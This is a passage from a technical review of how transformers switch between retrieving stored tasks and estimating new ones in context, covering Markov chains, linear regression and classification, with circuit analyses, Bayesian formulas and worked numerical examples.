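To find these circuits, Gibson and colleagues split the transformer into 23 connections, disabled them one at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. They disabled a connection by replacing the vector passing along it with its average over 512 sequences, which removes whatever is specific to the current sequence. They then kept the connections that mattered most and disabled all the others at once, to check that these were enough.

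The researchers traced the two estimation circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the two retrieval circuits in one trained on 32. The reduced circuits' predictions stayed fairly close to those of the full networks. With 64 or 128 chains, however, the bigram-retrieval circuit performed poorly on its own and recovered only when the researchers restored many more connections. Both numbers are near the lower threshold, where a switch between retrieval and estimation seems most likely and a complete circuit would be most useful.

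### Transplanting a task vector

Gibson and colleagues also gave the task vector a more demanding test at 128 chains. They saved the output of the second attention layer while the network processed a sequence from one chain, then inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network switched to the first chain's transition matrix but still predicted from the current symbol of the second sequence. In the example above, inserting a task vector from chain 2 should change the prediction after the last A from 80% B to 60% A.

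That combination is hard to explain with an induction head. An induction head's output describes only what followed the current symbol, so if the first sequence ended in C, the transplant would carry over the probabilities for C. A task vector has to work for any current symbol. Transplanting the output of the first attention layer also worked for unigram retrieval.

Yan and colleagues obtained a similar result by setting the summary directly. In their networks trained on three chains, they moved it to random points inside the triangle described earlier, where each point represents a blend of the chains. The divergence between the network's predictions and those of the intended blend fell from 0.23 to 0.06 nats. When they assigned the corners to the wrong chains, the divergence stayed between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, so the position within the triangle matters.

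### What the task vector contains

A task vector could hold the probabilities of the stored chains, or hold the transition counts and leave the last layer to identify the chain. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover each kind of information from the task vector. For comparison, they built one summary to identify chains and another to record transitions.

The transformer's task vector revealed the chain better than the summary built for transitions did, as long as there were few enough chains for the network's width. It never revealed the transitions better than the summary built for identifying chains did. This suggests that the vector mainly represents how probable each stored chain is, at least when there are few chains.

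They also estimated how much information the task vector carries about which chain produced the sequence. The maximum is $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ chains, or 5 bits for 32, and the estimate rose towards this maximum during training. The context length was always 128, so the increase reflects better encoding rather than longer sequences. Better evidence for sharpening along the context comes from Yan and colleagues, who found that the summary moves towards the correct corner as symbols accumulate.

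### Looking for the stored matrices

If retrieval looks up stored transition probabilities, they should be somewhere in the weights. Park and colleagues searched for them in the last feedforward layer. Each of its 256 neurons adds a fixed vector to the output when it is active. The researchers converted each vector into next-symbol probabilities, then picked the neuron whose probabilities best matched each row of a transition matrix.

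| Training chains | Divergence for rows of training chains | Divergence for rows of new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 nats | 0.17 nats |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An untrained network scored 0.34. The rows of new chains are the better comparison, because the best of 256 neurons will match almost any row fairly closely. Only the network trained on four chains shows a clear difference, which emerged during training as bigram retrieval became dominant.

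The small gap at 64 chains is weak evidence against storage. A network with 256 neurons could give each of the 40 rows in four chains its own neuron, but 64 chains have 640 rows. It would have to combine several neurons to produce a row, and Park and colleagues found that reconstructing a row did take more neurons as the number of chains grew. Their search measures only resemblance and doesn't test whether disabling a neuron damages predictions for the matching chain.

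### One circuit can do both jobs

The task recognition head can support estimation as well as retrieval. The stripped-down network from the first section could only pool pairs and decode the result, yet it came close to bigram estimation without an induction head. With a task vector of about 100 numbers, the network has room to store the frequency of every pair, and the last layer can then pick out the pairs that start with the current symbol.

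In the nine-pair example, A→B makes up three ninths of the pairs and no other pair starts with A, so the decoder could work out that B always followed A.

When trained on few chains, even a reduced network wide enough to hold the whole matrix identified stored chains and generalised poorly. The full transformer behaved similarly when Gibson and colleagues forced its second attention layer to average evenly. With vectors of about 100 numbers, it still went through all four phases, including bigram estimation.

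Finding a task vector therefore does not prove that a network uses retrieval. For the same reason, a network could in principle move from retrieval to estimation without changing circuits, if its last layer decoded the same pooled summary differently as the context grew.

### Can both circuits run in one network?

Gibson and colleagues traced retrieval and estimation in different networks, so their results don't show whether one network can use both on the same sequence. In a two-layer network with one attention head per layer, both circuits would have to share the second layer's head, which must concentrate on matching positions for estimation but attend evenly for retrieval.

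Park and colleagues observed both patterns in one training run with 64 chains. At step 855, during bigram estimation, the second layer attended to the positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. By step 110,133, during bigram retrieval, its attention was almost even again. At checkpoints between phases, the attention maps closely resembled a weighted average of the two patterns. One head may therefore serve both strategies at once, though Park and colleagues leave causal tests of this to future work.

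Sharing a head would not by itself make the model switch between retrieval and estimation as the context grows. In Gibson and colleagues' simplified head, once the first layer reliably records the previous symbol, each position whose previous symbol matches the current one receives a fixed multiple of the attention that other positions receive. With ten states, about a tenth of the positions match. If the multiple is nine, half of the attention goes to matches and half to everything else, whether the context has 50 symbols or 500. The switch would have to come from elsewhere, such as the last feedforward layer, which might rely on the task vector only when that vector is close to a stored chain's task vector.

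Yan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the two strategies can coexist. They studied Markov chains and dice in six-layer networks, and linear regression in 16-layer networks. In networks trained on three common tasks and many rare ones, they looked for two sets of directions in the internal vectors. The first set distinguishes the common tasks. They found the second, which is at right angles to the first, by searching for directions that matter on rare tasks. They removed each set in turn from the middle layers and measured how much of the benefit of context disappeared.

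| Material | First set removed: common tasks | First set removed: new tasks | Second set removed: common tasks | Second set removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

(Above 100%, the network predicts worse than it would without any context.)

Removing random directions instead of the second set lowered performance on new tasks by only 2% to 3%. So retrieving the common tasks and estimating new ones depend on largely separate parts of the network's internal vectors. Yan and colleagues also found that the second set encodes statistics of the context, which estimation would require.

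Geometry is one reason to expect some separation between the two sets of directions. The three common tasks span only a two-dimensional plane, while a row of six transition probabilities has five free parameters, so a network can't represent every possible row accurately using only that plane. This argument weakens as the number of stored tasks grows, and it doesn't require the two sets of directions to be at right angles.

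These directions are not circuits, and Yan and colleagues say that they do not yet explain how the network generalises to new tasks. The experiment also compares different sequences, with retrieval on common tasks and estimation on new ones, and its percentages combine early and late predictions. It therefore does not show whether the network switches from one strategy to the other within a single sequence. Removing each set of directions at different positions in the same unfamiliar sequence could test this. If the network first retrieves and then estimates, removing the retrieval directions should change its predictions much more after 20 symbols than after 400, while removing the estimation directions should change them much more after 400.

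## When does a regression model stop recalling a task and start fitting the examples?

In linear regression, retrieval and estimation each have an exact formula for any number of examples, so one can calculate what an ideal predictor should do and compare a trained network with it. Lin and Lee used these formulas to explain why error can rise before it falls as examples are added, and why examples with wrong labels can improve predictions at first but worsen them as their number grows.

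### The two ideal predictors

Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of $d$ coefficients. An example is a random input $x_i$ with the label $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $k$ examples, a predictor estimates $w$ and multiplies the estimate by the new input.

Suppose the predictor has stored $M$ equally common vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$. The best estimate is then a weighted average of them:

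$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{m} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(m)}}{\sum_{m} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_m=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(y_i-w^{(m)}\cdot x_i\right)^2.$$

Raventós and colleagues call this retrieval predictor dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. A stored vector's weight falls exponentially as its squared error on the examples grows.

If $w$ could instead be any vector, with every coefficient drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

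$$\hat w=\left(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the labels. This is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients, and it uses no stored tasks.

Raventós and colleagues use eight coefficients and a noise variance of 0.25. In this setting, the expected squared error of ridge, excluding noise in the label, is 8 with no examples, about 4.3 after four, 1.5 after eight and 0.3 after 15.

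On a familiar task, retrieval can need far fewer examples than fitting. Each label supplies at most about 1.75 nats of information on average, so three examples could be nearly enough to pick one of 64 stored vectors, and six to pick one of 16,384.

On a new task, retrieval alone can make the error rise and then fall, as in early ascent. After three examples, retrieval usually selects a stored vector that fits those three inputs but is no better than a random guess in the other five directions. With 64 stored vectors, the error rises from 8 to between 9 and 10. More examples then rule out the worst matches, and the error falls to about 5, roughly the squared distance to the nearest stored vector.

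However long the context, retrieval predicts best on familiar tasks and ridge regression predicts best on new ones. As with the coins, a learner benefits from switching between them only if it is uncertain whether the task is familiar or new.

### What the diversity threshold measures

The main network of Raventós and colleagues had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. It behaved like dMMSE with up to about 64 training tasks, and its predictions moved gradually towards ridge as the number of tasks increased beyond that.

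Training on two or four times as many sequences per task made the network less like ridge when the number of tasks was below the threshold, which lies between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge, although dMMSE would have achieved a lower training loss. A smaller network had a lower threshold, at about 3,000 tasks, and training it for four times as long did not move the threshold. This makes it unlikely that the networks above the threshold were simply undertrained.

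The stored vectors were also still too sparse for the two predictors to agree. With 16,384 of them, the nearest one to a new vector is typically at a squared distance of about 1, several times the error of ridge after 15 examples. Raventós and colleagues confirmed this by testing networks on tasks halfway between two training vectors. A network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as dMMSE, one trained on 1,024 did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge.

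They also tested whether the network was retrieving imprecise memories of its training tasks. They replaced each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this smoothed predictor at moderate diversity, so imprecise storage alone does not explain its success.

The published distances are averaged over all 16 predictions in a sequence, so they can't show whether a network switches strategy as the context grows. The network trained on 1,024 tasks lies between dMMSE and ridge on average. It might blend the two throughout, or it might start close to one and finish close to the other.

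Definitions based on performance don't settle whether a model is recalling a task or fitting the examples. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, equates retrieval with success on familiar tasks and "true" in-context learning with success on new ones, but a network that always used ridge regression would succeed on both without retrieving anything.

### Clusters of tasks

In the regression model of Lin and Lee, tasks come in clusters, and cluster $m$ supplies a fraction $\pi_m$ of the training sequences. Each sequence has a new task drawn from near its cluster's centre, so retrieval here means recognising a cluster rather than recalling a particular vector.

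A task in this model includes the typical input as well as the rule. Each cluster has a centre $w_m$ for the rule and a centre $\mu_m$ for the average input, so the inputs are evidence about the task even before any labels appear. The equivalent in a language model would be guessing the task from the subject of the questions without using the answers.

Four numbers set the spreads. Within a cluster, rules vary by $\sigma_w$ and average inputs by $\sigma_\mu$. Within a task, inputs vary by $\sigma_x$ and labels have noise $\sigma_y$. Given $k$ examples and a new input $x_{k+1}$, the best prediction is

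$$x_{k+1}\cdot\sum_m\tilde\pi_m\,\tilde w_m,$$

where $\tilde\pi_m$ and $\tilde w_m$ are the updated weight and centre of cluster $m$. When the clusters are tight, the weights follow

$$\ln\tilde\pi_m\approx\ln\pi_m-\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}\frac{\|x_i-\mu_m\|^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(y_i-w_m\cdot x_i)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}+\text{constant}.$$

A cluster gets less weight if it fits the inputs or the labels badly. The sum over inputs has one more term than the sum over labels because it includes the new input, whose label is missing.

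Lin and Lee assume that the examples in the prompt follow a fixed rule $w^*$ without noise. The earlier one-dimensional formula for the updated centres then becomes

$$\tilde w_m=w^*+\Big(I+\delta_w\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}(w_m-w^*),\qquad \delta_w=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2}.$$

As examples accumulate, the inverse matrix shrinks towards zero and every centre converges to $w^*$, even those of clusters unrelated to the task.

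Lin and Lee also compared this predictor with ridge regression with almost no penalty, in six dimensions. With few examples, using the clusters gave better predictions. From about six examples, ridge did better, because six noiseless examples determine the six coefficients exactly. The cluster predictor still allows for noise in the labels. The gap was small when the clusters were wide.

### A wrong cluster that learns the right rule

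Lin and Lee's simplest example has one coefficient and two equally common clusters. Cluster A has inputs around +1 and the rule $y=-x$. Cluster B has inputs around −1 and the rule $y=x$. The prompt's inputs are around +1, which suggests cluster A, but its labels follow $y=x$, which suggests cluster B.

The inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor assumes label noise with a standard deviation of 2. An average input then gives 2 nats of evidence for A, and an average label gives 1 nat for B, so each example adds a net 1 nat for A, the wrong cluster. The new input adds 2 more, so the log odds for A start at about $k+2$.

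Both clusters are tight, with $\sigma_w=\sigma_\mu=0.05$. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives approximately the following averages:

| Examples | Log odds for cluster A | Slope at A's centre | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 10 | −0.98 | 7.8 |
| 43 | 39 | −0.90 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 72 | −0.78 | 6.3 |
| 800 | 134 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3,200 | 71 | 0.60 | 0.3 |

At first, the predictor leans towards A but still gives B some weight. The first few examples remove most of that weight, and the error approaches 8, the error of following A's rule completely. The error takes about 43 examples to return to its starting level.

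The predictor assigns the task to the wrong cluster, A, throughout, and the odds in favour of A are still extremely high after 3,200 examples. The error falls because the examples have moved A's centre from a slope of −1 most of the way to +1, so the predictor's rule is nearly right.

Lin and Lee simulated this case and similar ones in more dimensions. They report that retrieval dominated up to about 32 examples, after which the error fell. That number depends on the chosen widths. Halving $\sigma_w$ cuts $\delta_w$ to a quarter, so the centres take four times as many examples to move the same distance. If $\sigma_w$ were ten times larger, the error would fall from the first example.

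### The early-ascent theorem

The theorem generalises this example. For every cluster, add up its average mismatch with the prompt per example:

$$\frac{\|\mu_m-\mu^*\|^2}{2\sigma_x^2}+\frac{\mathbb E\left[\left((w_m-w^*)\cdot x\right)^2\right]}{2\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average input in the prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the cluster with the smallest total. In the example, the total is 1 for A and 2 for B, so $\alpha$ is A.

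The theorem applies when the clusters are tight enough and following the rule of cluster $\alpha$ completely gives a larger error than predicting with no examples. The ideal predictor then does worse at some number of examples than with none.

The reason is easiest to see when the clusters are so tight that their centres cannot move. More examples then change only the weights, and in the long run all the weight goes to $\alpha$. By assumption, following $\alpha$ is worse than the starting prediction. Real clusters have some width, but if it is small enough, the weights come close to this limit before the centres have moved far.

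Low label noise can prevent early ascent. With a noise variance of 1 instead of 4, A's mismatch would be 4 and B's would still be 2, so the labels would outweigh the inputs and retrieval would pick the cluster with the right rule. Early ascent therefore requires both a misleading input and a predictor that gives the labels too little weight to correct for it.

The theorem establishes that the error rises, but not how high it gets or where the rise ends. For the later fall, Lin and Lee prove a separate upper bound on the error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/(\delta_w k)^2$. This bound is very loose in the example. It drops below 8 only after 1,600 examples, when the error is already about 0.9.

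Lin and Lee also found early ascent outside linear regression. It appeared when the rule was a small neural network, and when the rule added a fixed amount to whole-number inputs, wrapping around at six to give whole-number labels. In linear regression, the effect persisted with moderate noise in the prompt's labels. In all these cases, they chose the training clusters to produce early ascent, so the simulations show that it can happen but not how often to expect it.

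### Why wrong labels can help and then hurt

Bounded efficacy follows from the same formula when the goal changes to predicting with $w_\alpha$, the rule of the cluster nearest to the prompt. The examples still follow $w^*$, so their labels are slightly wrong for this goal.

Suppose two clusters have slopes +1 and −1 and identical inputs around +1. The intended slope is +1, but the examples have a slope of 0.5. With the same noise and $\sigma_w$ as before, each example adds about half a nat of evidence for +1, because 0.5 is closer to +1 than to −1. The predictor starts with a slope of zero and an error of 2. After 20 examples it has identified the right cluster, and its error is close to zero. But the examples also pull the cluster's centre towards 0.5. After 800 examples the slope is about 0.75 and the error is 0.13. With unlimited examples the error would reach 0.5.

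Lin and Lee's theorem gives an upper bound on this error for sufficiently tight clusters and a particular range of context lengths. One part of the bound covers the risk of using a wrong cluster, and it shrinks exponentially with $k$ or with $\sqrt k$. The other part covers the movement of the right cluster's centre, and it grows with the square of $k$ at first, then levels off at the error of following the wrong labels completely. The bound therefore falls while the predictor is identifying the cluster, and rises once the centre has moved far enough to add noticeable error.

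An upper bound on the error can fall and then rise even if the error does not. This bound also contains a term that shrinks only as $e^{-\sqrt k/8}$, so it is still about half its original size after 32 examples. The worked example and Lin and Lee's simulations are better evidence for the pattern. The simulations showed this pattern with little or no extra noise in the prompt's labels. Lin and Lee argue that random labels should have a similar effect, because the inputs can still identify the cluster while the labels eventually move its rule away from the right one. They then tested this in language models.

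Learning corrects a mistaken retrieval in early ascent but undoes a correct one in bounded efficacy. The predictor cannot distinguish the two cases because it fits the labels it receives in both.

### One formula, and how closely networks match it

In this theory, the same Bayesian formula gives the prediction after one example and after a thousand, so the model doesn't switch algorithms. "Retrieval" and "learning" describe which part of the formula is changing the prediction more. By contrast, in Park and colleagues' account of early ascent in Markov chains, separate strategies take over from each other.

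The theory also describes an ideal predictor rather than a particular network. Lin and Lee assume that training has reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, and their theorems do not involve layers or attention.

To see whether real networks come close to the ideal predictor, they trained ten-layer transformers on about 7.7 million sequences each and plotted the results against the number of examples. They varied the width of the clusters, their number (from 4 to 20) and the number of dimensions (from 2 to 32). The transformers approximated the ideal predictor in all these settings, but less closely with more clusters or more dimensions.

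That agreement may not extend to networks trained on a fixed set of tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested a smoothed predictor that also has a Gaussian cluster around every stored vector, and their transformers beat it on new tasks. Their training data contained only the stored vectors, though, so dMMSE was the ideal predictor for that data and the clusters were a guess about what the network had learned. Lin and Lee's training data did contain clusters, so their theory is best supported when training covers a few groups of similar tasks and the network sees a new member of a group each time.

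### Tasks outside the training range

A task can also be unfamiliar because it comes from a region that training left out entirely. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew the vectors for training from a cap on a ten-dimensional sphere. The cap contained every direction within a chosen angle of a central direction, so an angle of 180° covered the whole sphere. They trained a separate network for each angle from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°, on sequences of 50 examples.

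Networks trained on caps of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and badly outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including in directions nearly opposite to the cap's centre. With noisy labels, this threshold rose to about 135°. The ideal predictor for the training data assigns zero probability to vectors outside the cap, so the networks again generalised by departing from that predictor.

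Goddard and colleagues varied the context length on tasks inside the cap and compared the networks with least squares. With few examples, the specialised networks did better. For a 15° cap, this is because guessing a vector near the centre gives a squared error of only about 0.06 with no examples, while least squares still has an error of about 0.1 after nine noiseless examples and becomes exact with the tenth. With a long context, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares, so it never fully replaced its prior knowledge with information from the examples. The networks trained on wide caps followed least squares closely at all lengths, although their error did not reach zero after ten examples.

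A switch from retrieval to estimation would be most informative outside the cap, where prior knowledge misleads the network. The main tests there used the full 50-example context, so they show which networks can eventually fit an unfamiliar task, but not whether those networks start by predicting a vector inside the cap.

### When the rule changes partway through

So far, every example in a prompt has followed the same rule. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) changed the rule partway through the prompt without warning. Their prompts began with up to 20 examples of a linear function of two inputs and continued with up to 20 examples of a quadratic one. The network then had to predict another value of the quadratic function. The researchers also tested the reverse order.

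They trained the networks in three ways:

- Sequential training used only linear functions in the first half and only quadratic functions in the second.
- Mixed training used linear functions in the first half and both kinds in the second.
- Random training used both kinds throughout.

Each training sequence followed a single rule, without noise. A prompt that mixes examples from two rules therefore has zero probability under the training distribution. Bayes' rule doesn't define a prediction for such a prompt, so the networks' response depends on how they generalise.

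When no linear examples came first, the error fell almost to zero after more than two quadratic examples, as expected for a function with two unknown coefficients. Starting with linear examples made recovery much slower. The more linear examples there were, the larger the error, and each additional quadratic example helped less than the one before. The number of quadratic examples needed to recover depends on how many linear examples came first and how the network was trained. Rød and colleagues report recovery as curves and don't give a single number.

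Sequentially trained networks recovered fastest and randomly trained ones slowest. After a long linear opening, extra quadratic examples barely helped the randomly trained networks. But the advantage of sequential training may have little to do with adapting to change. The sequentially trained networks spent the second half of training on quadratic functions alone, and they did much worse when the prompt changed from quadratic to linear. Rød and colleagues interpret this as forgetting. If a network has partly forgotten linear functions, the linear examples interfere less with fitting the quadratic ones that follow. The mixed and random networks had similar errors in both directions, so comparing those two is fairer, and the mixed networks recovered better after long openings.

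A predictor that never identifies the type of function would also recover slowly, so the slow recovery does not show that a network first identifies the function as linear and then revises that. Suppose the predictor fits a single quadratic function to the whole prompt by least squares. The linear examples then act as noise and pull the estimated coefficients towards zero. After 20 linear and 10 quadratic examples, this predictor would still have nearly 60% of the error of always guessing zero, and after 20 of each it would have about a third. Its error also grows with the number of linear examples and falls more and more slowly as quadratic examples are added.

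This simple fit might explain an odd result from the sequentially trained network. When there were very few quadratic examples, putting a few linear ones before them reduced its error. Rød and colleagues suggest that the linear examples bias the network towards smaller quadratic coefficients. Pooling all the examples would have the same effect. They leave comparisons with standard regression formulas to future work. These could show whether the networks stop using the old examples after the change or keep averaging them in until the new ones outnumber them.

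## Does the number of examples change strategy in classification?

In regression, every example is evidence about the same hidden rule. In the standard classification experiments, each item has its own label, so most examples in the context are irrelevant to the query, the final item, whose label the network has to predict. The network can recall that label from its weights, or estimate it from the context by finding a matching item and copying its label.

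### Telling recall from copying

Suppose item X always has label 23 during training and item Y always has label 24. If the context contains both pairs and the query is X, recall and copying both give 23. Changing the context separates them:

| Context | Query | Recall | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 23, Y 24 (as in training) | X | 23 | 23 |
| X 24, Y 23 (swapped labels) | X | 23 | 24 |
| P 23, Q 24 (new items) | P | no stored label | 23 |
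| Y 24, Z 25 (no match) | X | 23 | nothing to copy |

Swapped labels are the most informative test because copying from the context gives the swapped label, while recall gives the label learned in training. A network might copy labels for new items, where it has nothing to recall, but still use recall for familiar ones. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained on 1,600 classes of items gave the swapped label less than half the time at every stage of training. With 12,800 classes, they gave it more than half the time for part of training.

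Stored labels and context labels always agree in training, so the training data don't determine which the network should follow when they conflict. Which one it follows depends on what it happens to learn.

### Copying arrives suddenly in training

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) trained networks with two attention layers and a small classifier on sequences of eight items, using 32 possible labels. At first the networks only learned to guess among the labels in the context, which raised accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Accuracy then jumped as an induction head formed, which let the networks find the matching item and copy its label.

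Networks relied more on copying labels from the context when there were more classes, when items within a class varied more, and when the query's class appeared more often in the context. If a few classes were common and many were rare, a network could learn to recall the labels of the common classes and copy those of the rare ones.

Reddy also varied the number of items per sequence and the number of labels. The networks reliably learned to copy when there were more labels than items, but not when the numbers were equal and each label appeared exactly once. In one such test, only two of six networks learned to copy. When every label is present, guessing among the context labels is no better than guessing among all labels, so the networks lack the easy first step that normally leads to copying.

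### A race that depends on training length

Nguyen and Reddy used a simpler design in which each token contains both an item and its label, so a single attention layer can do the matching. The two labels are +1 and −1. In their simplified model, recall and copying each produce a score, and the sign of the total decides the label. With $N$ items in the context, one of which matches the query, the copying score is

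$$w\,\frac{e^{\beta}\,\ell_c+\sum_{j\ne c}\ell_j}{e^{\beta}+N-1},$$

where $\ell_c$ is the matching item's label and the sum covers the other labels. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours the match, and $w$ sets how much the output relies on attention.

Both numbers start near zero and at first grow at a rate proportional to $c/N$, where $c$ is the average probability that recall alone gives to the wrong label. As the network memorises more items, $c$ falls and copying develops more slowly, so copying never develops if memorisation finishes first.

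The time needed to learn copying is proportional to $N$, the number of items per training sequence, while the time needed to memorise $K$ items grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The value of $K$ above which copying is learned faster than memorisation should therefore grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. Nguyen and Reddy trained transformers with different values of $N$ and $K$ and measured an exponent of 1.41. Doubling $N$ thus raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7, so longer sequences favour recall even though they give the network more context to use.

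The memorising part of the model could learn every dataset tested, from 500 to 50,000 items, so limited storage does not explain the threshold. Near the threshold, whether a network learned copying depended on its random starting weights, much as in the Markov-chain race that Gibson and colleagues describe.

An easy first step also helped Nguyen and Reddy's networks learn copying. With 100 items in the context, guessing the more common label is right about 54% of the time, because the query is one of those items. When every sequence contained exactly 50 of each label, this guess was no better than chance, and far fewer networks learned copying.

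The effect of training length depends on the design. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues use separate tokens for items and labels, with new ones in every sequence, so recall is impossible. They prove, for a simplified network, that the time to learn copying grows with $N^2$. The second layer can learn to match only through a signal from the untrained first layer, and that signal is itself proportional to $1/N$. Nguyen and Reddy join each item and its label in one token, so their network doesn't need that first layer. This probably explains why their learning time grows only in proportion to $N$.

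### Copying that fades

Singh and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images, including three of the query's character and three of another. The networks learned to copy, then gradually lost the ability over as many as 50 million training steps, even though their training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked.

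Using more classes slowed the decline. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, at least while the experiment ran. Penalising only the feedforward layers or the image-processing layers also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. This fits Nguyen and Reddy's result that copying faded when they penalised attention more heavily than the feedforward layers. In both cases the network moved away from the strategy whose weights were penalised more heavily. However, copying did not fade in Reddy's smaller networks.

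Wider networks copied better at their peak and lost the ability more slowly, which suggests that the two strategies compete for space in the vectors. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that language models can also alternate between stored and flipped labels during training.

### The hybrid that replaces it

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, by some of the same researchers, examines what replaces copying. They trained two-layer networks without feedforward layers on 12,800 classes, with only two labelled images per sequence. By the end of training, the networks used the hybrid strategy mentioned in the first section, which uses stored labels but chooses only among those in the context.

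For example, if X had label 23 in training and the context is Y 23, Z 25, the hybrid outputs 23 for X, even though the context pairs 23 with Y. In tests of this kind, the network chose the correct label from the two 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network was right only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% by chance. It had stored which label belongs to which item, but could rarely produce the label unless it was in the context to copy.

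When the labels are swapped, so that X is labeled 24 and Y is labeled 23, the hybrid strategy gives 23 and copying gives 24. In this test, the same network showed both strategies between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, relying less on copying and more on the hybrid as training continued.

The two strategies compete in the first layer. For copying, each label's position has to attend to the item before it, but for the hybrid it attends to itself. The second layer does nearly the same job in both strategies, finding a label and copying it to the output. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the networks behaved almost as before.

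Because the two strategies share this layer, the hybrid can also help copying develop. When the researchers trained networks on sequences with newly shuffled labels, where only copying works, learning stalled. When they gave the networks the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid, copying developed quickly. This layer helped even when it came from a network that had never learned to copy, as long as that network had trained on about 10 million to 32 million sequences. But once a network had fully learned the hybrid, further training on ordinary sequences did not produce copying.

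Copying lasted when the matching image in the context was identical to the query, rather than another drawing of the same character. According to the researchers, copying normally requires matching images that vary, while the hybrid matches the query to a fixed label. Identical images remove that disadvantage, and copying then persists because networks learn it faster.

### What happens when a trained network receives more examples?

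The sudden arrival of copying, its decline and the rise of the hybrid all happen over training time, and the results for different values of $N$ concern training length. None of these results concerns context length at test. Singh and colleagues leave the effect of context length as a question for future work.

There is also less reason to expect a switch as the context grows than with Markov chains or regression, because the network needs only one matching example to copy the label. More examples can make a match more likely. If a context contains 100 random items out of 10,000, it has about a 1% chance of including the query. A network might recall the label when there is no match and copy it when there is one. It would then switch suddenly wherever the match appears, without accumulating evidence, and most of these experiments guarantee a match anyway.

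The chance of a repeat also matters in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads were very weak or absent in language models trained on sequences of 32 tokens, where repeats are less common.

Extra examples also compete for attention. In Nguyen and Reddy's formula, suppose $e^\beta$ is 900 and $w$ is 10, and recall favours the old label of a relabelled item with a score of 2. If the other items' labels cancel out, adding more of them has this effect:

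| Examples in context | Attention on the match | Copying score | Probability of the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9.0 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 4.7 | 94% |
| 3,600 | 20% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.8 | 24% |

As the context grows, the network would move from copying to recall, the opposite of the shift from retrieval to estimation in earlier sections. But this happens only if the number of matches stays fixed. If 1% of the examples match the query at every context length, the matches keep about 90% of the attention and the network does not switch.

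Switching from recall to copying would make more sense if labels were unreliable. Suppose an item has two possible labels, its stored label is correct with odds of 99 to 1, and each label in the context is right 80% of the time. Each matching example with the other label multiplies that label's odds by four, so the stored label is still more likely after three such examples, but the other is more likely after four. An ideal predictor would therefore change its answer as these examples accumulated, just as in the coin example. The main experiments above use consistent labels within each sequence, so learning this rule would not help a network in training.

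Some experiments on language models vary the number of examples at test. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotions, reports that accuracy levelled off after about 16 to 32 examples when there were two classes, but was still improving at 128 examples when there were more. The context is less likely to include the query's class when there are more classes, but with ten equally common classes, 32 random examples would still include it 97% of the time. Further gains would have to come from something else, such as closer matches or a better idea of where one class ends and another begins. So one example of the right class, which is enough when items in a class are nearly identical, may not be enough for real texts that vary within a class.

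The labels in that study were correct, so recall and copying would often give the same answer. Its accuracy curves therefore can't show which strategy the models used, or whether they changed strategy as the number of examples grew.

Irrelevant examples may harm some models more than others. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with different kinds of examples in their contexts. Models trained with examples similar to the query were more likely to copy labels and were less accurate when the test examples were unlike the query. The paper suggests that the irrelevant examples distracted these models, or that the models had learned less of the task in their weights. These results concern the similarity of the examples, not their number.

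The number of examples could also matter because it affects whether any label has appeared twice. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters copied arbitrary labels only after some label had repeated. With two labels, a repeat is certain by the third example, but with many labels it could take many more examples.

A direct test would be to give a trained network one relabelled item and then add unrelated items without changing anything else. If competition for attention matters as the formula predicts, the network should return to the stored label as the context grows. Adding copies of the relabelled item instead should make the network favour the new label.

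## Do language models move from recognising a task to learning it as examples are added?

Researchers have no exact formulas for retrieval or estimation in a language model, so they change the labels in the prompt and see how the answers change. They usually call retrieval "task recognition" and estimation "task learning".

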